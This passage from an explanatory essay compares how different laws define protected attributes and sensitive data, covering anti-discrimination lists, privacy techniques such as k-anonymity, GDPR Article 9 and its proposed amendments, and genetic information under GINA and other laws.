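Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of grounds with a semi-closed list of exceptions. The named attributes would guide companies and courts, and judges could still respond to new practices. The proposal reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it. How much remains depends largely on how clearly a statute defines what a new attribute must have in common with the listed ones.

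### Six national and state lists

South Africa already has a similar rule. Section 9 of its constitution puts the word "including" before its list of attributes, which leaves the list open. Its main equality statute, passed in 2000, binds companies as well as the state. It covers discrimination on an unlisted ground if the discrimination causes or perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or seriously affects a person's rights in a way comparable to discrimination on a listed ground. In 2018 a court accepted poverty as a ground in a case about the allocation of police officers in Cape Town. Visser would probably lose under this test, since €60 a year is hardly comparable to racial discrimination.

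The other five laws in the table have closed lists. Under New Zealand's *Human Rights Act 1993*, for example, people can complain only if the treatment was linked to a listed ground, as the New Zealand Law Commission explains. The India column covers Article 15 of the country's constitution. The Queensland column covers the Australian state's Anti-Discrimination Act and uses the full list published by the Queensland Government (2018).

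| Attribute | UK | Canada (federal) | India | South Africa (constitution) | New Zealand | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | From 16 | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Under "sex" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Married people and civil partners | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
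| Caste | Not named | No | Yes | Not named | No | No |
| Language | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Political opinion | No | No | No | Not named | Yes | Yes |

The table omits the scope of each law. Article 15 mainly restricts the Indian state, but it also bars private owners from excluding people from places such as shops and hotels. In 2005 India's Supreme Court let a housing society limit its membership to Parsis, a religious minority. Separate Indian statutes cover disability, HIV and transgender people. Canada's federal act applies to federal bodies and to industries such as banking and air travel, while provincial laws cover most other employers and landlords.

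Several jurisdictions besides New Zealand protect political opinion, although Wang calls New Zealand unique in doing so. The Queensland Government (2024) lists "political belief or activity" as a protected attribute, and the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Protected attributes* (2023) uses the same wording for Victoria. In its *Discussion Paper Appendices*, the Queensland Human Rights Commission compared nine sets of Australian laws and found political belief in six. The EU Charter, the European Convention and South Africa's employment equality statute also include political opinion. New Zealand's protection is broad because it also covers people for not holding a particular opinion, according to Community Law's *The illegal grounds of discrimination*.

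An attribute missing from one list may still have some protection elsewhere in the law. The Equality Act covers philosophical belief, and in 2009 a British appeal tribunal accepted that this could include a belief that climate change is urgent. British employees can also claim unfair dismissal over their political opinions without the minimum period of service that most such claims require. Parliament introduced this exception after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 in favour of a bus driver whose employer had dismissed him when he became a councillor for a far-right party.

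*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, by Simson, Fabris and Kern, includes a table of the attributes protected by six human rights documents, from the UN, Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia, the Americas and the EU, and by two sets of rules, on US lending and EU hiring. Only race and religion are in all eight. Sex is in seven, and the Southeast Asian declaration lists gender instead. Language is in all six human rights documents but not in the lending or hiring rules. Political opinion is in four of the eight, and marital status is only in the US lending rules.

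Researchers can use the table to find attributes they have overlooked, but should not use it to decide what is lawful. Its US lending column merges the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with the Fair Housing Act, so the combined list suits a mortgage but not a car loan. The column headed "UN Charter" actually refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table also does not distinguish open lists from closed ones. The Universal Declaration's list omits age but ends with "other status", so a blank in that column means only that the attribute is not named. A blank in the EU hiring column is much closer to an exclusion.

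### How the lists came to differ

Some protected attributes respond to a country's own divisions. India's constitution names caste because caste rules had kept people out of schools, temples and even wells, which Article 15 specifically mentions. In Northern Ireland, where religious and political loyalties overlapped during decades of conflict, a separate law forbids discrimination based on religious belief or political opinion. The Equality Act, which mostly does not apply there, does not list political opinion. A local dispute can also be enough to create a protected attribute. The Queensland Law Handbook (2021) includes "residing in regional communities" among that state's attributes, which protects people who live near large mines and other resource projects. It is meant to let them share in the benefits of projects that might otherwise fly in workers from distant cities.

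Constitutional powers also limit which attributes a legislature can protect. The EU treaty provision behind several of the equality directives covers only sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Political opinion is listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Charter does not extend that power, so the EU could not use this provision to ban landlords from discriminating on political grounds even if all 27 governments agreed.

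Other entries result from bargaining. In 2013 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, pressed for a ban on caste discrimination, and the government reluctantly agreed to a compromise. Parliament amended the Equality Act to require ministers to make caste an aspect of race, which had previously been optional. No minister did so. In 2018 the government announced that it would repeal the duty and rely on the courts, because an appeal tribunal had held that "ethnic origins", which the Act already covers, could include caste in some cases. In April 2026 the duty was still in the Act. Because the Act mentions caste but does not yet protect it in its own right, a British worker who complains of caste discrimination has to argue that the treatment was a form of ethnic discrimination.

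Section 14 of the same Act, another compromise, would let someone claim direct discrimination because of a combination of two attributes, such as race and sex. Parliament passed it in 2010, but as of April 2026 no government had brought it into force.

Courts sometimes add protected attributes that legislators left out. In 1991, a Christian college in Alberta dismissed Delwin Vriend because he was gay. The province's human rights statute had a closed list without sexual orientation, and its legislature had repeatedly declined to add it. But Canada's constitution has a semi-closed list, and in 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada used it to read sexual orientation into the Alberta statute, so the printed list was no longer complete. A semi-closed list in a constitution can thus extend a closed list that binds private employers. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius' three categories do not show this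 when applied to one law at a time.

### What the word "sex" covers

Two countries can use the same word for a protected attribute and still protect different people. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide what "sex", "man" and "woman" mean in the Equality Act. The case began with a 2018 Scottish law that set targets for the number of women on public boards and defined "woman" to include some trans women. For Women Scotland, a campaign group, challenged the law, and a Scottish court struck down the definition because equal opportunities are a matter for the UK Parliament.

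The Scottish government then issued guidance that used the Equality Act's own definition of a woman, which it said included a trans woman with a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal gender. For Women Scotland sued again. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act refers to biological sex, which Doughty Street Chambers (2025) summarise as a person's sex at birth, so a certificate does not change someone's sex under the Act.

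The Court gave several reasons:

- The Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 used the words in their biological sense, and nothing suggested that Parliament had changed the meaning when it replaced that act in 2010.
- The Act's rules on pregnancy apply to women, and would not work if "woman" depended on a certificate.
- Employers and service providers could not tell which trans people had certificates, because that information is private.
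- A word should keep one meaning throughout the Act, including in its rules on single-sex services and sport.

The Court limited its ruling to the meaning of these words in the Act. Trans people keep their protection under a separate attribute, gender reassignment, whether or not they have a certificate. A trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

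The effects went well beyond public boards. From June 2025, the Football Association barred trans women from women's football in England. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, rewrote its draft code of practice for service providers and sent it to ministers that September.

The Supreme Court based its ruling partly on how Parliament had drawn up the list of protected attributes. In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice held that dismissing someone for gender reassignment was sex discrimination. The UK could have left gender reassignment under "sex", but in 1999 it added specific rules for it and did not redefine "man" or "woman". Other legal systems group these attributes differently.

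| Law | Pregnancy | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|
| UK Equality Act | Separate attribute | Separate attribute, "gender reassignment" |
| Canadian Human Rights Act | Part of sex | Separate attribute since 2017 |
| Queensland Anti-Discrimination Act | Separate attribute | Separate attribute |
| New Zealand Human Rights Act | Part of sex | Part of sex, according to official guidance |
| Indian constitution, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Part of sex, by a 2014 court ruling |
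| US Title VII | Part of sex | Covered through sex, by a 2020 court ruling |

The New Zealand entry comes from *Discrimination and distinguishing between different groups*, a guide for people who draft that country's laws. Counting listed attributes is a poor way to compare countries, because a short list may have broad entries. A narrow definition does not always mean narrow protection, either. In *Bostock*, the US Supreme Court assumed that "sex" referred to biological distinctions between male and female. It still held that an employer who dismisses someone for being transgender discriminates because of sex, since the decision depends on the person's sex at birth.

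A fairness test that compares women with men needs to account for these differences. Suppose a British employer rejects a trans woman because the interviewer perceives her as a woman and does not want to hire a woman. If the dataset records sex at birth, she is counted among the men, and her rejection slightly narrows the measured gap between the sexes. Yet she could sue for sex discrimination, because her claim would depend on what the interviewer believed.

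## Sensitive attributes in privacy and data protection

In privacy work, a *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic whose disclosure or use can harm a person, such as a diagnosis. Specialists in database privacy would not usually call sex a sensitive attribute, although all six of the national and state laws compared above cover it. In much fairness research, the term means the attribute that the researchers are testing. Data protection law has its own definition, which is usually a list of the kinds of data that organisations must handle with extra care.

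### How a table without names can give away a secret

Suppose a hospital removes the names from six patient records and sends the records to a researcher.

| Age | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | F | 4021 | HIV |
| 34 | F | 4022 | HIV |
| 42 | M | 4021 | Asthma |
| 47 | M | 4025 | Diabetes |
| 53 | F | 4033 | Asthma |
| 58 | F | 4036 | Depression |

The sensitive attribute is the diagnosis, because a patient may want to keep it secret. Age, sex and postcode are *quasi-identifiers*, characteristics that do not name anyone but together can help to find a person in the data. If someone with access to the table knows that it includes their neighbour, a 34-year-old woman at postcode 4022, they can find her row and learn that she has HIV.

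In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that people could be identified in medical records released without names. Massachusetts had released such records of state employees' hospital visits. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the hospital records of the governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his zip code. Using 1990 census data, she estimated that date of birth, sex and zip code would single out 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 percent.

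Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a defence called *k-anonymity*. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. The hospital can achieve this for k = 2 by making the values less precise.

| Age | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | F | 402* | HIV |
| 30–39 | F | 402* | HIV |
| 40–49 | M | 402* | Asthma |
| 40–49 | M | 402* | Diabetes |
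| 50–59 | F | 403* | Asthma |
| 50–59 | F | 403* | Depression |

The snooper can no longer tell which of the top two rows belongs to the woman next door, but he still learns her diagnosis because both rows list the same one. In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *l-diversity* to address this. It requires every set of rows with the same quasi-identifiers to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, that means at least l different values.

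The hospital could make the table 2-diverse by merging the top four rows into one block, with ages 30 to 49, either sex and postcode 402*. Two of the four patients in the block have HIV, so the snooper's estimate for his neighbour falls from 100 percent to 50. That is still higher than the one-third of patients in the whole table who have HIV. If he knows that she doesn't have asthma, his estimate rises to two-thirds. Anyone who can rule out asthma for the 58-year-old woman will know that she has depression. A later method, *t-closeness*, limits how far the mix of diagnoses in any block can differ from the mix in the whole table.

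These defences make fairness research harder. After the merger, the table no longer shows the sex of four of the six patients, so nobody can use it to compare how the hospital treats women and men. Privacy engineers make the quasi-identifiers less precise and leave the secret column intact, but the quasi-identifiers are often the attributes that a fairness test needs.

Whether a column is sensitive or a quasi-identifier also depends on what the person looking at the data already knows. Someone who knows that a colleague has a rare disease could use the diagnosis to find her row and learn her postcode. If she is hiding from a violent former husband, revealing her postcode may be more dangerous than revealing her diagnosis.

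### What fairness papers mean by "sensitive"

If the same hospital tested whether women waited longer than men for treatment, many fairness papers would call sex the "sensitive attribute". The diagnosis would be an ordinary feature, useful for comparing patients with similar medical needs. Privacy and fairness researchers would therefore label the table's columns in almost opposite ways.

The documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, tries to prevent this confusion by explaining that the phrase "sensitive features" suggests that a system's designers should be sensitive to these features when they assess fairness. It says that some of these features, such as age and gender, may raise privacy concerns, while others, such as left-handedness, do not. The word "sensitive" also does not mean that a model should ignore the feature. Fairlearn's developers avoid "protected attribute"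 because it comes from discrimination law and they want the toolkit to apply more widely.

This definition is clear but unusual, because it makes sensitivity depend on the designer rather than on the data. A privacy officer who reads that a model uses "sensitive features" probably wouldn't guess that the phrase could include left-handedness.

*On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, which keeps "sensitive" for privacy and "protected" for discrimination, needs both words because its subject is what happens to fairness when people scramble their own data before handing them over. Each person reports the true value of an attribute with probability

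p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise reports one of the other values at random. Here k is the number of possible values, unrelated to the k in k-anonymity, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. For an attribute with two values and ε = 1.1, p is 0.75, so about a quarter of women would report that they were men.

In the experiments on the Adult dataset, gender was the only protected attribute, but gender, age, race, marital status and native country were all sensitive. Training models on scrambled data generally reduced the disparity between groups, and scrambling several attributes reduced it more than scrambling one. The researchers tested the models on the original, unscrambled data, so the smaller disparity reflected a change in the models' decisions. An auditor who had only scrambled answers would face the same problem as one who guesses sex from first names. With a quarter of the answers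 wrong, the 15-point gap would appear to be 7.5 points.

Even this paper returns to the field's usual wording when it defines statistical parity as independence between the prediction and the "sensitive attribute", although the correct term under its own definitions is "protected". It also assumes that a protected attribute is always sensitive. This is convenient for an experiment but not true in European law, where sex is protected but not listed as sensitive data.

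### The list in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, calls its list "special categories of personal data". Article 9 covers:

- data that show a person's race or ethnic origin, their political opinions, their religion or philosophical beliefs, or whether they belong to a trade union
- genetic data, and biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone
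- data about health, sex life or sexual orientation

An organisation may not process special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or the needs of medical care. Processing includes collecting and storing data as well as using them. The exceptions must be read narrowly, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, an article on the tension between discrimination law and data protection law.

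The list goes back to concerns about discrimination as well as privacy. In 1973 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, passed a resolution on electronic data banks in the private sector. It advised that companies should generally not record, or at least not pass on, information about people's "intimate private life" or "information which might lead to unfair discrimination".

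These reasons are different, and only one may apply to a given item on the list. Trade union membership is hardly intimate, but people can lose their jobs because of it. In 2009 the UK's data protection regulator raided a firm called the Consulting Association and found a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 construction workers, many of whom were listed because of union activity. By contrast, someone's sex life is intimate even if no employer or landlord would act on it.

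The current list developed over decades. A 1981 Council of Europe treaty named racial origin, political opinions, religious and other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. The EU's 1995 data protection directive added trade union membership and moved criminal convictions into a separate provision. The GDPR then added genetic and biometric data, and named sexual orientation alongside sex life.

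### Where the GDPR and the equality directives differ

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared the special categories with the attributes protected by the EU's equality directives. Most of the protected attributes are on both lists, but six items are on only one.

| Attribute | Protected by an EU equality directive | Special category data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
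| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | No | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | No | Yes |
| Biometric data | No | Yes, if used to identify someone |

Age and sex are probably missing from Article 9 because so many ordinary activities depend on them. A ban with narrow exceptions would affect schools, sports clubs and anyone who checks a customer's age before selling alcohol. The omission does not show how much discrimination people suffer because of their age or sex. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that, on a broad reading, Article 9 could sometimes cover either one, for instance as data about health. A record that someone's legal sex has changed might reveal medical treatment.

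The table covers only the directives, and national laws can provide some of the protections the directives lack. Dutch equality law, for example, forbids discrimination based on political opinion.

Even in the rows with two yeses, the laws differ in scope. The GDPR covers all health data, while the Employment Equality Directive covers only disability. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer had disclosed health data by writing on a website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. But an injury that soon heals is not a disability, and the same court held in *Chacón Navas* that sickness is not a protected attribute in its own right. Similarly, the GDPR covers a person's sex life as well as sexual orientation. The Dutch blood banks defended their rule as one about sexual behaviour, not orientation, but that distinction would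 not have taken their data outside Article 9.

These differences affect which fairness tests an organisation can run. A European employer that wants to compare shortlisting rates for women and men can record applicants' sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules. To make the same comparison by ethnicity, it needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 or a separate legal basis, such as the one in the EU's AI Act for some kinds of bias testing.

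### Sensitive data in California, China and India

*Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) describes how extra protection for sensitive data has spread from European law to privacy statutes around the world. But the lists of sensitive data vary between laws, as lists of protected attributes do. The table compares the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act and its regulations, and China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

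| Information | GDPR | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, religion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric data | If used to identify someone | If used to identify someone | Yes |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Political opinions | Yes | No | Not named |
| Immigration status | No | Yes | Not named |
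| Precise location | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bank account details | No | With a password or access code | Yes |
| All data about children | No | Under 16, if the business knows their age | Under 14 |

California's list is partly about theft and surveillance, not only discrimination. It includes passport numbers, which a thief could use to impersonate someone, as well as account passwords and the contents of private messages. Since 2025 it has also included neural data, which come from measuring activity in the nervous system. The legal protection is weaker than in Europe. A Californian business may generally collect sensitive information without asking first, but consumers can tell it to limit its use of the information to a set of necessary purposes.

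China's statute treats information as sensitive if leaking or misusing it could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. The items it lists are examples, so an attribute marked "not named" in the table may still be sensitive. A 2020 draft listed race and ethnicity, but legislators removed both from the final version. A company that relies on consent must obtain separate consent for sensitive information.

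India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no category of sensitive data. The same basic rules apply to a blood test result as to any other personal data, although the Act has stricter rules for children's data. It also requires the government to consider the "sensitivity" of data when deciding which organisations should have extra duties, but doesn't define the word. An earlier bill, which the government withdrew in 2022, listed caste or tribe as sensitive data. The Act gives caste no special status, although caste is a protected attribute in India's constitution.

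Under the timetable that the Indian government published in November 2025, most of the Act's obligations begin in May 2027. Until then, companies must follow rules from 2011, which do have a category for sensitive data. It includes passwords, financial details, health, sexual orientation and biometric data, but not caste, religion or political opinions.

A fairness paper that calls an attribute "legally sensitive" should name the law, because privacy laws differ on what counts as sensitive. A bank balance, for example, would usually be sensitive under Chinese law but not under European law.

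### Data that reveal something indirectly

A problem with all these lists is that people can often infer a listed fact from an unlisted one. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. OT, the director of one such organisation, refused to submit a declaration, which would have included the name of his spouse or partner.

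Readers will usually infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, whether the partner is a man or a woman, even though Article 9 does not list partners' names. The Court held that data count as special category data if someone can discover a listed fact from them through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". It reasoned that a narrower reading would undermine the stronger protection the law was meant to provide. It also found that publishing partners' names online went beyond what was strictly necessary to prevent corruption.

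Later judgments extended the principle. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data from other companies' websites and apps, the Court held that visits to some of them, such as dating sites, could reveal special category data, regardless of whether the information was correct or Meta was trying to obtain it. In 2024 the Court held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

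These rulings affect the common practice of guessing people's race for a fairness test. If a European organisation guessed Ana Keller's race from her surname and address, the guess would count as data about racial origin even if it was wrong. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly conclude that if Article 9 stops an employer from asking for applicants' ethnicity, the employer cannot get around the ban by inferring ethnicity from other data.

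The Court has not said how likely an inference must be. Anyone can draw a conclusion from a partner's name, but drawing one from a shopping list may take a statistical model. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tested such a model in 2013, using the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly distinguished them 88 percent of the time. For a Black and a white American, the figure was 95 percent. Few of the gay users had liked pages obviously connected to their orientation, so the model relied mostly on weaker clues, such as their taste in music and television.

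### Solove's case against lists of sensitive data

The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that inference makes the category of sensitive data unworkable. If ordinary data count as sensitive whenever they support a sensitive inference, and modern analysis can draw such inferences from almost anything, then all personal data are probably sensitive. The law would then no longer single out any particular data for extra protection. Shops would need an exception under Article 9 to keep records of what their customers buy, which most have never sought.

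Solove also has a more basic objection, which is that lawmakers can learn little about what to regulate from the nature of data, even if nobody could infer anything from it, because harm depends on how people use the data. A list of a church's members is harmless when the treasurer uses it to send out a newsletter, but dangerous when a government that persecutes the church has it. A home address is on none of the lists above, but a stalker could use one to find and kill someone. He wants protections to be proportionate to the harm and risk involved in collecting, using or sharing the data.

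In 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law. It held that no data are trivial any more, because automatic processing can link and combine them in so many ways. The court concluded that all personal data need some protection, which is consistent with listing certain kinds of data that need more.

One way to keep lists of sensitive data workable is to treat fewer inferences as sensitive. The UK's data protection regulator has taken the view that whether inferred data fall under the special rules depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. In California, the right to limit the use of sensitive information applies only if a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about people. *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (Quinn and Malgieri, 2021) proposes relying mainly on the organisation's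 purpose, while also covering sensitive inferences that are reasonably foreseeable. Under any of these approaches, a shop could keep its sales records as long as it did not use them to work out who was pregnant or ill.

However, a test based only on purpose would be too lenient, because it would miss unintended inferences. A lender's model might learn to use certain surnames as a proxy for ethnicity without anyone at the lender intending or noticing it. Discrimination law could still apply, because EU law does not require intent for indirect discrimination, but under such a test data protection law would offer no extra safeguard before the harm occurred. Quinn and Malgieri's backstop would help here, because it is easy to foresee that surnames can reveal ethnicity.

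Another reply is that harm is hard to predict when an organisation collects data. In the 1930s, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. After the German invasion of 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. An official assessing the risks in 1935 would have had to foresee the occupation to see the danger. A rule against recording religion without a strong reason would not have depended on that foresight. Solove could answer that a good risk assessment should consider such possibilities, but organisations that assess their own risks have a motive to overlook remote ones.

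Lawmakers can also combine the two approaches, as the GDPR partly does. It requires an organisation to assess the impact of any processing likely to create a high risk for people, whether or not the data are on the Article 9 list. Home addresses can therefore receive more protection when their use is dangerous.

Solove's argument is strong against a rule under which any possible inference triggers a ban, but weaker against the lists themselves, because a short list can work reasonably well if the law limits which inferences count. Neither the Court of Justice nor the critics of its rulings have settled where to set that limit.

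### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In 2025, the European Commission considered narrowing the special categories while drafting the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A leaked draft would have restricted most of the categories to data that directly reveal a listed fact, which would have largely reversed the effect of C-184/20. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal in November 2025 and instead proposed new exceptions to Article 9.

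One exception is for biometric verification, as when someone unlocks an account with a fingerprint that stays on their phone. The other is for developing and operating AI systems. Developers often train these systems on huge collections of text from the internet, which inevitably contain facts about people's health, religion and politics.

The national governments agreed on their joint negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to allow both uses of sensitive data, with new safeguards.

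As written, the safeguards for AI would be fairly strict. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that special category data could be in the training data only incidentally, not through deliberate collection by developers. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would be of little use to an employer that wanted to collect applicants' ethnicity to test a hiring program, because that collection would be deliberate.

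The Council's text also has a rule on *pseudonymised* data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names, and this rule could matter just as much for sensitive data. The governments added it but rejected the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data. As KIberblick describes the rule, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. Article 9 covers only personal data, so it would not apply to that recipient even if the data were diagnoses. If the hospital in the earlier example replaced its patients' names with codes, the researcher's legal duties would depend on whether he could identify the 34-year-old woman from her age, sex and postcode.

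Privacy groups oppose the package. In its statement *AI*, the Austrian campaign group noyb accuses the governments of creating "massive loopholes" for AI. A year after the Commission published its proposal, a large coalition urged EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in an appeal carried by LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany's objections were partly about the effects on business.

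None of this is law yet, so Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it still apply. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a text, and they can't begin negotiating until Parliament adopts its own position. Rudl expected Parliament to do so in February 2027, but the date may slip. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split in the largest party group had paused Parliament's talks.

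## Genetic information as a test of the four terms

Wang claims that genetic information is sensitive and protected, but neither demographic nor social. This is true of most genetic test results in most places. But laws define genetic information differently and often don't cover the decisions people fear most, and a gene variant can become a social attribute once people start classifying one another by it.

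Helen Brandt, a hypothetical 36-year-old woman, has a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene that normally helps prevent tumours. Her mother had breast cancer, but Brandt is healthy.

### What counts as genetic

The GDPR defines *genetic data* as personal data about inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about a person's physiology or health. Such data come "in particular" from analysing a biological sample.

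The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) defines *genetic information* as information about a person's genetic tests, their relatives' genetic tests, and diseases in their relatives. It also includes the fact that someone asked for genetic counselling. GINA's employment provisions (United States Code, 2011) define a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects "genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes". A genotype is the version of a gene that a person has. Under the regulations, relatives include great-great-grandparents and the children of first cousins (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

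| Item | Genetic information under GINA | Genetic data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 test result | Yes | Yes |
| Mother's breast cancer | Yes | Usually not, but may be health data |
| Diagnosed illness | No | Usually not, but health data |
| DNA ancestry test | Yes | Probably; also reveals ethnic origin |
| Self-reported ethnicity | No | No, but reveals ethnic origin |
| Sex, as recorded on a form | No | No |
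| Alzheimer's protein test | No, unless it detects a genotype | Usually not, but health data |

GINA covers the mother's cancer because family history is a rough indicator of genetic risk that anyone can obtain by asking. If the Act protected only laboratory results, an employer could ask Brandt about her mother instead. Such a rule is less necessary under the GDPR, because health data are also special category data and, according to the preamble, include information about disease risk.

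An illness that a worker already has, or a "manifested" disease, is not genetic information under GINA, even if its cause is genetic. If an employer dismissed Brandt because she developed cancer, she would have to challenge the dismissal under the ADA. However, the regulations do not count a disease as "manifested" if the diagnosis rests mainly on genetic information, which prevents one way around GINA.

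Ancestry tests are hard to classify under the EU definition. A report that someone is 40 percent Irish does not obviously give information about their physiology or health, although the underlying DNA file does. GINA's regulations avoid this problem by listing ancestry and paternity tests as genetic tests.

An employer can therefore break GINA without learning anything about anyone's health. Atlas Logistics, a company in Georgia, tried to find out who was leaving faeces in its warehouse by having a laboratory compare the faeces with cheek swabs from two workers. Neither man matched. The company argued that the comparison revealed nothing about disease, but in 2015 a federal court held that it was a genetic test, and a jury awarded the men about $2.2 million.

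The protein test is the hardest item to classify. A test that only measures proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease falls outside GINA, as a cholesterol test does. But some Alzheimer's blood tests also identify which version of the apoE protein a person makes. That part of the test would count as genetic because it reveals whether the person has APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease.

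### How sensitive it is

*AB 1798 (Wilson)* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the usual reasons for treating genetic data as sensitive: the data can predict disease and reveal facts about relatives, and people cannot change their DNA after a leak the way they can change a password.

Some genetic variants strongly predict disease. More than 60 percent of women with a harmful BRCA1 variant develop breast cancer during their lives, compared with about 13 percent of women generally. People with the full form of the mutation for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, are almost certain to develop it if they live long enough. However, most variants associated with common diseases change a person's risk only slightly.

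Huntington's also shows how one person's test can reveal another's future. Suppose a man's maternal grandmother had the disease. His mother had a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and he had a 25 percent chance. If he tests positive and nobody on his father's side has the disease, his mother almost certainly has the mutation too. Anyone who sees his result and knows the family history can infer this, even if she has chosen not to find out.

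DNA can also identify people who have never taken a test. In 2018, California police found a serial killer, Joseph DeAngelo, by uploading crime-scene DNA to a genealogy website and tracing his distant cousins. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that year that searching a database of about 1.28 million people would find a third cousin or closer relative for roughly 60 percent of people of European descent. In a hospital's table, a DNA sequence would therefore be both a sensitive attribute and a quasi-identifier.

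Some genetic facts are harmless, such as whether a person has wet or dry earwax, which depends mostly on a single gene. Wang's claim is therefore easier to defend for a whole DNA file than for every fact in it. A file is likely to become more revealing, because researchers keep finding new associations between genes and diseases.

### Where the law protects it

GINA makes genetic information a protected attribute in health insurance and in employment, except at employers with fewer than 15 workers. The EEOC's *Fact Sheet* says covered employers may never use genetic information in job decisions. If an employer learns that heart disease runs in a worker's family, it may not move him out of a job it considers too stressful, even to protect him.

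Employers also may not ask for genetic information, except in six narrow situations, such as a voluntary wellness programme. GINA rules out disparate impact claims, although it provided for a commission to reconsider this after six years. If a neutral hiring rule excluded BRCA1 carriers at a higher rate than other women, the disparity alone would give the carriers no claim under the Act.

GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and *Polygenic risk scores in the clinic* lists lending and education as further gaps. Some states have their own rules for insurance, but almost all of these let insurers use a genetic result that has a convincing link with illness or death, such as a BRCA1 variant.

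The table applies six bodies of law to Brandt while she is healthy.

| Law | An employer rejects her for her variant | A life insurer charges her more for it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Unlawful, with 15 or more employees | Lawful |
| California | Unlawful | Generally unlawful from 2027 |
| EU equality directives | Not covered | Not covered |
| Canada (federal) | Unlawful in federally regulated industries | Unlawful to use her result without written consent |
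| UK | Equality Act does not name genetics | Against an industry code |
| Australia | Unlawful, as a possible future disability | Unlawful since October 2026 |

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on "genetic features", but it gives people little protection against private employers or insurers. National law can fill the gap. In 2004, a court in Darmstadt ruled for a teacher whom the German state of Hesse had refused a permanent post because her father had Huntington's disease. Five years later, Germany passed a statute on genetic testing that forbids employers to discriminate because of genetic characteristics.

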